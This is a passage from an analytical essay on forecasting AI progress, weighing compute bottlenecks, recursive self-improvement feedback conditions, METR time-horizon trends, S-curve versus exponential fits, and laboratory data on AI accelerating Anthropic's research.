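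Neither result deserves much confidence. The sample has only 27 observations, each covering one laboratory in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no separate data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of large experiments constant in the second model, so the data can't show what happens when it changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate has somewhat better data behind it, but if the simpler model were right, adding training compute shouldn't have changed the answer so much.

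Davidson has a more basic objection to taking $\rho$ from the rest of the economy. In the studies that estimate it, the ratio of labour to capital usually changes by about a factor of two. AI could multiply research labour by thousands or millions, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range. The manufacturing data also reflect the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a small survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. Their median guess was six times.

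Evidence from the history of AI also seems to support easier substitution between labour and compute. In the comments on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a reader pointed out that the ratio of labour to compute in AI research has already changed by orders of magnitude. If the two were strongly complementary, one of them should have become a severe bottleneck by now. Davidson found this persuasive against the argument that total compute is the bottleneck, but less so against the argument that large experiments are.

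Davidson also argues that more efficient algorithms let a laboratory run more experiments of a given quality on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the largest scale matter, and that their number doesn't rise because better algorithms also make the largest models harder to match. Davidson replies that this number has fallen over the past decade, as training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, yet algorithms kept improving. That is a problem for the strictest version of the bottleneck, though research staff grew over the same years and may have made up for the drop in experiments. Estimates of algorithmic progress are also too rough to rule out a moderate slowdown.

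Small experiments would be the best way around the bottleneck, but they may miss the most valuable discoveries. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help large models most take the most compute to find and test. This agrees with the finding in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that most efficiency gains depend on scale. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) suggest a more hopeful explanation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which is that laboratories looked for methods that used new compute well because they had plenty of it. If compute stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for methods that work at small scale, as university researchers already do, though nobody knows how many such methods there are.

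Davidson also expects laboratories to reorganise their work once AI labour is abundant. Economists often find weaker bottlenecks over longer periods, perhaps because firms invent new ways to produce things. Firms may take decades to do this, but fast AI systems might do it in days or weeks. Davidson thinks the least constrained route to better AI matters most, since a laboratory can choose among several.

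He also considers a maximum speed-up below 10 implausible, which rules out most economic estimates of $\rho$. This is his weakest argument, because the maximum speed-up is what's in dispute. He discussed it with AI researchers, and there are concrete ways to save compute, such as stopping unpromising experiments early. But listing possible savings doesn't show that they add up to a tenfold gain.

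Davidson puts the likely range for $\rho$ at −0.2 to 0 and expects compute to matter mainly in the later stages. With equal weights, a thousandfold increase in labour makes progress 32 times faster at $\rho = 0$ and about 10 times faster at −0.2, which is already a considerable difference. He gives a 10–40% chance that AI could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

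### Thorstad's argument and the problem of independence

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad cites bottlenecks as one reason to doubt that self-improving AI would quickly become far more intelligent than people. Progress depends on improving many things, so one slow process can hold up the rest if nothing can replace it.

Bottlenecks, like the ten steps in the 2043 estimate, are unlikely to be independent, so listing more of them may not strengthen the case for a cap. An AI that designs much better experiments reduces the need for both compute and human judgement, and a laboratory that runs short of one input will put more effort into using less of it.

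The connections can also make things worse. Laboratories need chips to run experiments, train models and operate AI researchers, so a chip shortage could affect all three. Thorstad's argument doesn't assume that the processes are independent, because it requires only one essential process that is hard to speed up.

### When does the feedback sustain itself?

The argument so far has assumed that research labour grows, without explaining why. In practice, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which can help find further improvements. This feedback is usually called recursive self-improvement, but METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) notes that some people use the term for any such feedback, while others use it only for growth that is fully autonomous or faster than exponential.

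Cunningham and colleagues therefore use a narrower term, self-sustaining acceleration. It means that AI progress keeps getting faster even when the number of human researchers and the supply of compute stay fixed. Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency and $\dot{A}$ the amount by which it improves in a year. The growth rate is $\dot{A}/A$, so it rises only if a 1% increase in $A$ raises $\dot{A}$ by more than 1%. That percentage response is an elasticity, written $\varepsilon$, and it has two parts:

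$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term describes whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. The second describes the feedback loop in which better algorithms raise capabilities ($C$) and higher capabilities speed up research. If their sum is below 1, AI still contributes to its own progress, but not enough to keep the growth rate from falling.

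Each bottleneck weakens the loop at a particular point:

- Human labour limits research if AI can't do some essential part, such as judging which ideas are promising.
- Compute limits it in several ways, because laboratories need chips for experiments, for training, and for running the AI systems that do the research.
- A lack of good data makes it harder to turn better algorithms into more capable models. Some experts think that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, while others find that better algorithms reduce the amount of data a model needs.

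The loop may also be strong for a while and then weaken. If training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them, the total compute needed can fall by at most half, however efficient that process becomes. This is Amdahl's law again. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. A spurt can also end because one process is already close to its maximum efficiency. For example, a program that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency.

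Some evidence suggests that AI agents face such limits. In a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found some improvements cheaply, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People kept making gains for longer, at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1% increase in speed. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts the same pattern more widely, with more repetition and waste as developers add agents and compute. But the experiment covered only one task, and better agents may find improvements that these ones missed.

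More capable AI also earns more revenue, which pays for chips and data. This economic feedback loop is slower, but it could relieve some of the shortages that limit the first one.

### Was the feedback strong enough in 2026?

To estimate the strength of the loop, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into a product of three quantities:

$$\text{return to research} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

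Here $R$ is total research effort. They estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. At that return, research effort must double each time efficiency doubles, or the growth rate falls. They also estimate that doubling efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by about 4.5 points. The feedback therefore sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain doubles research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

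The actual gain appears to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which works out to 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, so they conclude that the feedback wasn't yet strong enough, though it seems to be getting stronger.

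The conclusion is reasonable but depends heavily on uncertain inputs. Another estimate has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would lower the threshold to about 7% per point, and the loop would already be strong enough if the fourfold figure were right. But a tenfold gain would by itself add 15 points a year to the ECI, about as much as the best score has been rising, leaving no room for any contribution from growth in compute. The threshold may also be too low. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding rose a hundredfold in six months. If total research inputs are now growing faster than threefold a year without a matching increase in progress, the return to research is lower.

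An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last eight points, it would be 17% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect some increase in the gain per point, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

### Naam's estimate

The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In a September 2026 guest essay for the blog Noahpinion, he estimates that the loop would have to become roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects AI to progress very rapidly compared with almost any other technology, but he doesn't expect a sudden jump to superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

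Two assumptions could explain much of the gap between this and the figures above, where raising 9% to 15% takes a factor of less than two. The first is how far to trust the fourfold figure, since a METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. The second is how much a gain in researchers' productivity speeds up research as a whole, since research also depends on compute. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, a given percentage gain in its productivity raises total effort by only about a third as much.

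The table uses the 15% threshold and assumes that each gain in productivity built up over the same 16 points.

| Gain in researchers' productivity | Required increase in loop strength if it applies to all research effort | Required increase if labour is a third of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.8 times | 5.3 times |
| 2 times | 3.6 times | 11 times |
| 1.4 times | 7.3 times | 22 times |

Naam's range fits most easily with moderate productivity gains and a large role for compute, both of which are plausible. Ho and Whitfill likewise find that compute bottlenecks greatly reduce the returns to research. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, had argued that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automated AI research. Some of Ho and Whitfill's estimates of the return were also above 1, but those estimates assume that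 labour and compute grow together. If only labour grows and compute makes up two-thirds of research effort, the estimates fall to a third of their value, which puts them all below 1. Their data are also weak, partly because Ho and Whitfill can't properly count the academic research that laboratories build on.

Naam's figure is less reliable as a forecast, because the loop's strength can change quickly. He relies partly on OpenAI data suggesting that its models could do research tasks without help 80% of the time only if the tasks took people about 15 minutes. That is good evidence against full automation in 2026, but progress can accelerate without it, because an AI that needs frequent help could still make every researcher much more productive. Whether the acceleration sustains itself depends on how fast the AI's help to researchers improves.

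Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* lists his other arguments, including diminishing returns and the lack of any visible acceleration. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas support the argument about diminishing returns with an economic model in which new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The argument that there is no visible acceleration has become harder to defend since METR found, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. But spending on compute was also rising, so this doesn't show that the loop sustains itself.

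### A limit on speed isn't a limit on capability

These models limit how *fast* AI can improve, but none shows that its capabilities must stop at some level. If the maximum speed-up is tenfold, AI research can still make ten years of progress in one year. If the feedback is too weak to sustain an acceleration, algorithms can keep improving, though by a smaller percentage each year.

For example, suppose the total elasticity is 0.5 and algorithmic efficiency initially grows at a rate that would triple it in a year. If human labour and compute stayed fixed, efficiency would increase 42-fold in ten years, compared with 59,049-fold if the initial rate had continued. Growth would slow severely, but efficiency would still reach 144 times its starting level after twenty years and continue rising.

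Even a self-sustaining acceleration may be less dramatic than the phrase "intelligence explosion" suggests. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can approach infinity in a finite time only if the time taken by each trip around the feedback loop shrinks quickly toward zero. If each new generation of AI takes at least a month to train and test, AI capabilities can grow faster than exponentially, but they remain finite at any date.

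Progress can stop completely if a model makes an input strictly necessary. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which better algorithms help only up to a point set by training compute:

$$C = \min(A, T)\cdot T$$

where $T$ is training compute. Once $A$ exceeds $T$, further algorithmic improvements add nothing, and capabilities stay at $T^2$ for as long as compute is fixed. Doubling the compute would then allow capabilities to rise fourfold, so the stop is a plateau, and how long it lasts depends on the supply of chips.

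## How far ahead can a fitted trend be trusted?

Economic models of AI research depend on quantities that nobody has measured well, such as how easily labour can replace compute. Instead of using these models, scaling optimists usually fit a line to what AI systems could do in past years and extend it, because they expect whatever kept progress going for seven years to keep it going for at least a few more.

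### The record behind the optimists' case

Scaling laws gave optimists an early reason for confidence. As long as a scaling law holds, developers can estimate how much a larger training run will reduce a model's prediction error before they pay for the run. METR's time horizons suggest a similar regularity in what models can do. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes. GPT-5 reached 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026.

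In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. These figures show no sign of a stall, but they deserve less trust than the earlier ones because they are second-hand and the human times for the added tasks are estimates.

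The steady growth doesn't come from METR's method. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that METR ignores release dates when it estimates a model's horizon, so the method doesn't force the horizons to follow a steady trend. They also scored 26 models by which tasks each one solved and how hard those tasks were for AI, without converting the scores into human working time. After rescaling, these scores rose almost exactly as METR's horizons had.

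The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which covers many more kinds of test, has also risen steadily, by 14 points a year since late 2024 according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's internal version has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that public models hide an acceleration. Anthropic's unreleased models make it hard to defend the reading that public models alone allow, which is a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace.

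AI models have nearly solved some very hard benchmarks within months. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. In June 2026, Epoch AI replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But the corrections can't explain much of the rise. Even if errors had made 42% of the original Tier 4 problems impossible, a score of 5% on the whole set would be only about 9% on the sound problems.

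ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.5% at its launch in March 2026 and 30% in July. The Foundation's September report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gave two scores for that model. Astra scored 62.7% with the Foundation's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own tools for managing long contexts. Only the 62.7% is comparable with the earlier scores, and it is still a gain of about 62 percentage points in six months.

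People choose benchmarks that current models almost completely fail, so a low starting score is partly by design. The speed at which scores then rise is more informative, and it has surprised even forecasters who used fitted trends. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes one case, in which researchers had measured how long a task models could do without writing out their reasoning. From data up to April 2026, they predicted that this horizon might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. A few months later, they estimated GPT-6 Astra's horizon at 15 to 40 minutes, with a plausible range from 8 minutes to an hour. Astra was also much better at the older ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles under the same restriction.

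### A chain of S-curves

Every method eventually stops producing gains, but optimists explain the long trend as a chain of S-curves, in which a new method takes off before the last one levels off. Moore's law is the usual precedent. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades because chip makers kept finding new ways to shrink them as older techniques reached their limits. Keeping up that pace came to require 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s, so the smooth curve depended partly on growing research effort.

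OpenAI has published a graph that looks like a chain of this kind. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and its logarithm is the prediction error in a scaling law. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the error of OpenAI's models after pre-training hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Most of the company's progress in those years therefore came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason. Pre-training then improved a lot from GPT-5.3 onwards. Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it had little text to test the models on. If the graph is roughly right, one source of progress stalled for years while another made up for it.

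Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, worked out the mathematics of such a chain. In their simplest model, capability is the product of $k$ technologies, each of which follows an S-curve:

$$f(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \sigma(x - i\alpha), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $x$ is time, and $\alpha$ is the gap between the inflection points at which successive technologies start to level off. Each technology adds about 1 to the growth rate of the product until its inflection point, and almost nothing soon afterwards. With five technologies, the growth rate starts near 5, drops to about 4 when the first levels off, and falls step by step to zero, so growth can look exponential for most of that time before it stops.

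A fixed set of technologies should therefore produce a gradual slowdown well before progress stops. METR's series has instead grown faster since 2024, which suggests that new improvements have arrived at least as quickly as old ones ran out. But Ge and colleagues are right that anyone who extends the exponential is predicting that this will continue. They think this would require another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, and they leave it to experts in the field to judge how likely that is.

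Some chains of successive technologies do end. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander gives the example of the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets, until ramjets reached their limit at about 3,500 km/h. The record still stands because nobody had enough of an economic reason to develop anything faster, and regulation was a further obstacle. Spacecraft show that faster flight was physically possible. The equivalent for AI would be investors giving up after one method levelled off and before the next was shown to work.

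### Why early data can't locate a ceiling

To see how late a ceiling becomes visible, compare an exponential curve $E$ with a logistic curve $L$, the standard S-curve, that starts out in the same way:

$$E(t) = a\,e^{rt}, \qquad L(t) = \frac{K}{1 + \frac{K}{a}\,e^{-rt}}$$

The constant $a$ sets the starting level, $r$ is the early growth rate, and $K$ is the limit that the logistic approaches. Dividing one curve by the other gives

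$$\frac{L}{E} = 1 - \frac{L}{K}$$

So when the logistic has reached a tenth of its limit, it is only 10% below the exponential. The table shows how the gap then widens if the early doubling time is four months.

| Share of the limit reached | Exponential relative to logistic | Time since the logistic passed 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | |
| 25% | 1.3 times | 6 months |
| 50% | 2 times | 13 months |
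| 90% | 10 times | 25 months |

METR can't measure horizons nearly precisely enough to detect a 10% gap. Its interval for one model ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, and its interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Suppose a model's true horizon is 16 hours. The matching exponential would be at 17.8 hours if the limit is 160 hours, and at 16.2 hours if the limit is 1,600 hours. No available test could distinguish these cases. Combined results from many models are more precise than a single result, but METR runs the models on the same tasks, so some of the errors don't average out.

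The same algebra does rule out some ceilings. A logistic curve's growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the limit it has reached, so at half the limit the horizon takes twice as long to double. Doubling times haven't lengthened like that, which makes a ceiling just above today's horizons unlikely. A ceiling ten times higher would barely have affected the data so far. Once the slowdown became visible, progress on this measure might largely stop within only about a year.

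### One forecast at three speeds

Even if no ceiling is near, a forecast depends heavily on the doubling time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave three, each for a different stretch of its data. If the horizon is 12 hours in February 2026 and doubles every $d$ days, then after $T$ days it is

$$H(T) = 12 \times 2^{T/d} \text{ hours}$$

Three years is 1,096 days. The last two columns assume that a person works about 2,000 hours a year, or 167 hours a month.

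| Doubling time | Data since | Horizon in February 2029 | In working time | One-month tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 2024 | 61,000 hours | 30 years | early 2027 |
| 131 days | 2023 | 4,000 hours | 2 years | mid-2027 |
| 196 days | 2019 | 580 hours | 3.5 months | early 2028 |

The fastest and slowest forecasts for 2029 differ by a factor of about 100. The fastest implies that an AI could do most of a career's work as a single task, and the slowest implies that it could do a summer project. Both come from the same chart, and choosing between them requires deciding whether the faster growth since 2024 is permanent.

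The disagreement about one-month tasks is much smaller. Under all three doubling times, AI reaches them within about two years of February 2026, earlier than METR's original forecast of within five years of March 2025. The ratio between the fastest and slowest forecasts doubles every 163 days, reaching a factor of five after one year. That is less than the ratio between the ends of METR's interval for a single model, 8.5 to 55 hours. After that, the choice of doubling time soon matters more than the measurement error.

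METR calculated these doubling times before March 2026, when it corrected a mistake in its statistical method. The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, and it lowers a long forecast by more. If it left the first horizon in two years of data unchanged and lowered the last by 20%, the 89-day doubling time would become about 93 days, and the forecast for 2029 would fall from 61,000 to 44,000 hours.

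GPT-6 Astra came out about seven months after Opus 4.6, so it offers a rough check on the forecasts. Starting from 12 hours, the three doubling times predict horizons of about 63, 37 and 25 hours at Astra's release. If Astra's horizon is about a working week, the middle forecast was the closest. METR had changed its tasks by then, so this is weak evidence against the other two.

Estimates for past years have moved as well. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. He had seen reasonable arguments for progress so much faster that the horizon might have reached 8 hours by then, but GPT-5's was little more than a quarter of that. Less than six months later, with new tasks and newer models included, METR's estimate of the doubling time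 since 2024 fell to 89 days.

The faster growth won't last if its cause was temporary. *METR Time Horizons* reports that horizons are growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. By then, reinforcement learning would use a sizeable share of all training compute, and Ord expected its easy gains to end at roughly that point. If the doubling time is still 3.6 months in November 2026, the slowdown won't have happened yet.

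### An S-curve forecast and what happened to it

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the latest of which was GPT-5.1 Codex Max from November 2025. The inflection point, where the curve stops getting steeper, was 6 June 2025, so on this fit the fastest growth was already over. They said they meant the fit to show how fragile exponential forecasts were, not to be a rigorous forecast itself, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible too.

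Their result depended partly on how they measured errors. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a 20% error counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, so a 20% error for GPT-5 counts over a thousand times as much as one for GPT-4, and a few models from 2025 largely determined the curve. By this measure, the S-curve fitted much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair, because each curve minimised a different kind of error and they tested both on the data used to fit them. METR's exponential had looked just as convincing on its own measure, with an $R^2$ of 0.98.

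A logistic curve reaches half its limit at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection date with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, so if the curve passed close to GPT-5, the curve's limit was below about four and a half hours. METR had already published a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, seven weeks before the paper's date, though that estimate was uncertain enough to be compatible with the curve. Eleven days after the paper's date, METR added Opus 4.6, whose horizon of about 12 hours was nearly three times that limit.

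The paper also contained a more flexible model, which multiplied the base model's ability by a factor for reasoning. The base model's S-curve had its inflection point in November 2024, just after the first reasoning model, and the inflection point for reasoning was predicted for June 2026. This version stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then levelled off. Its forecast was also too low, but so was the exponential. A horizon that started at GPT-5's level and doubled every seven months would have reached only about four hours by February 2026.

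So results from later models ruled out an S-curve that was about to level off, and they also showed that the original seven-month doubling time was wrong for 2026. An S-curve with a limit of several hundred hours would still fit the new data about as well as an exponential does.

Alexander's list of S-curves that people announced too early starts with the Wharton paper. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that steeply falling national birth rates would level off, but they kept falling. Almost every year, energy forecasters expected the growth in solar power to stop, but it continued. Alexander agrees that every exponential must flatten eventually, but he objects to treating this as evidence that it will flatten soon.

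The best way to predict when a trend will end, he argues, is to understand what drives it. An epidemiologist can forecast an epidemic from how fast the disease spreads and how many people can still catch it. Where nobody understands the process, he falls back on Lindy's law, which says that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. The reasoning assumes that people come across the trend at a random point in its life. If it has lasted $a$ years, the chance that it lasts at least another $s$ years is then

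$$P(\text{at least } s \text{ more years}) = \frac{a}{a+s}$$

Alexander dates the scaling era from 2019, so $a = 7$. The trend has a 50% chance of lasting another seven years and a 22% chance of ending within two.

This rule is a sensible default against someone who simply asserts that progress is about to stop, but it is less help to anyone relying on the fastest trend. It gives the overall trend since 2019 a 70% chance of lasting three more years, and the faster trend since 2024 a 40% chance, because that trend is only about two years old. The rule therefore supports the 580-hour forecast for 2029 much better than the 61,000-hour one.

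The rule also applies only in near-total ignorance, and people know quite a lot about some of the inputs. Spending, for example, can't grow 2.5-fold a year for another seven years without reaching absurd sums. Alexander reports that forecasters who model data centres and algorithms expect the current pace to be possible for "another few years", and he offers the rule to people who don't trust those forecasters. He thinks anyone who claims AI will never reach some worrying level should either produce their own model or explain why they reject the rule as a default. That is fair, but the rule doesn't support confident forecasts for the late 2030s either.

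### What METR's tasks can and can't measure

An accurate trend can still mislead if it describes the wrong thing. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's chart says almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. He gives several reasons:

- The tasks are unlike real jobs. A computer can score all of them, few of them punish a single mistake, and none requires work with other agents. In METR's first paper, no model succeeded on more than 30% of attempts at the messier half of the tasks.
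- Models may have seen some answers. Witkin could identify 35 of the 46 task families from HCAST, METR's largest source of tasks. Eleven of them had public solutions, and for another ten the tasks themselves were public.
- The human times rest on few people. METR used 286 successful attempts for 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task, mostly by engineers from its employees' professional networks. It paid them by the hour, which rewards slow work, though it also paid bonuses for speed.

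Not all of these problems affect the growth rate. If METR's testers took twice as long on every task as experienced staff would, every reported horizon should be halved, which would set the trend back by one doubling, or about four months. The growth rate would change only if that factor varied with task length. For example, if real working time is proportional to METR's measured time to the power 0.8, a doubling time of four months becomes five.

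Public solutions could have a larger effect, because a bigger model may memorize more of them. But memorization could produce the whole trend only if each new generation memorized answers to longer tasks than the previous one did.

The critique is stronger as a warning about how to interpret a 12-hour horizon. METR says its estimates probably overstate how long experts take, because its testers know less about each task than someone who does it as part of their job. It also finds that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. Its follow-up work found similar exponential growth in other fields, but with horizons of very different lengths. So the trend on METR's chart can be steady while horizons in real work are much shorter, as laboratories report.

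Nguyen and Fithian's analysis answers part of the objection about human times. METR had no usable measurements for 29% of its tasks, so it used expert estimates. Even so, human time predicts quite well how hard a software task is for AI. It is a much weaker predictor in video understanding and in a study of a wide range of economically relevant work, so the chart may not carry over to a whole job.

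They also found that, among the software tasks, those that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those that take 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. This irregularity affects only part of the range they analysed, which ends at about 30 hours. Beyond that, tasks could be unusually easy or unusually hard for AI, and nobody has the data to tell which. The forecast of 580 hours is about 19 times the length of the longest tasks they analysed, and the forecast of 61,000 hours is about 2,000 times.

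Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*. One degree on a thermometer is the same amount of warming everywhere on the scale, but no measure of AI capability has equal units like this. A test can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better, so the shape of a capability curve may be a product of the scale. For example, METR's horizons have grown exponentially while the ECI has risen in a roughly straight line, even though both describe many of the same models.

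This weakens claims that progress is accelerating or slowing, because both compare the sizes of different steps. It affects claims of a ceiling less, because if no later model ever beats a certain one, that is true on any scale that ranks the models correctly.

### Why prediction error doesn't determine abilities

Scaling laws can also fail when extrapolated, although they seem to avoid the problem of choosing a scale because prediction error has an exact definition. Researchers fit a scaling law over a certain range of model sizes and amounts of compute, and outside that range the slope can change, which is called a break. In the earlier example with $\alpha = 0.05$, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the error above the floor. If $\alpha$ halves at some point, the same increase then removes less than 6%. A researcher who had tested only smaller models would see a straight line and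 have no warning. A break can also make error fall faster, because a new architecture or better data can make the slope steeper.

Even a law that always holds predicts only the *average* error over a large body of text, which may barely change when a model gets much better at something people care about. Suppose that mathematical proofs make up 0.1% of the text and are about as hard to predict as the rest. If a model halves its error on proofs, its average error falls by only 0.05%. A small improvement in predicting punctuation could lower the average by the same amount but would matter far less.

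Abilities that need many correct steps can also seem to appear suddenly. Success rates multiply over the steps, so a small gain in accuracy per step can make a model far more likely to finish a long task. Even if that accuracy improves smoothly, a test that scores only finished tasks would show almost no progress and then a rapid rise. Predicting when that rise will happen from the prediction error requires knowing how the error relates to accuracy on each step, and which mistakes the model can repair.

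When OpenAI published its perplexity figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of error. The figures support his remark. OpenAI's pre-training error was nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, yet its models' horizon had grown 34-fold by GPT-5. Someone who judged AI only by pre-training error in 2025 would have seen a plateau.

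## What do data from inside the laboratories show?

Public test scores don't cover unreleased models or show how much AI helps with a company's own research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have data on both, and some of those data became public in the autumn of 2026. METR concluded from Anthropic's data that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Ramez Naam concluded from OpenAI's and Google's data that AI can do far less real work than benchmarks suggest.

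### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. According to the extracts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, and records of how much more efficient its algorithms had become. They also saw staff surveys and data on the company's spending on agents, and interviewed about 15 key employees. In a few cases Anthropic held back information it considered too sensitive.

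The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. Anthropic had reported a figure of 1.7 for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Three of these models finished training between July and October.

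Taking the other evidence into account as well, METR estimates that Anthropic's pace of progress on well-specified tasks is about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. That range is a judgement rather than a statistical interval. Two years of progress at the old pace would take about 18 months at 1.3 times that pace and eight months at three times.

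### Where did the extra speed come from?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. According to Infobae, METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI but considers that number very uncertain. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI's help Anthropic would have been only 1.2 times as fast as before. METR also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

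The result surprised METR's team. Research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, so a marked acceleration would probably take a remarkable increase in some other input. Rough figures show how large an increase. In the earlier example, effective compute grew 15-fold a year, fivefold from physical compute and threefold from algorithms. If capabilities rise with its logarithm, doubling their pace requires growth of 15 × 15, or 225-fold a year. Compute still provides a factor of five. Algorithms, which here include better data and training tasks, would have to provide a factor of 45 instead of three:

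$$\frac{\ln 45}{\ln 3} \approx 3.5$$

On a logarithmic scale, algorithms would have to improve about 3.5 times as fast as before. Either AI has made Anthropic's research far more productive, the AECI overstates the acceleration, or both are partly true.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because an individual's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) had made similar criticisms of a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, and had also objected to its sample size and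 the framing of its questions.

A twelvefold gain in productivity could still be consistent with a doubling of the overall pace. In the Cobb–Douglas formula with equal weights for labour and compute, 12 times as much labour makes algorithms improve $\sqrt{12} \approx 3.5$ times as fast, which is the speed-up the doubling requires. If labour's weight is only a third, algorithms improve 2.3 times as fast and the overall pace rises by about half.

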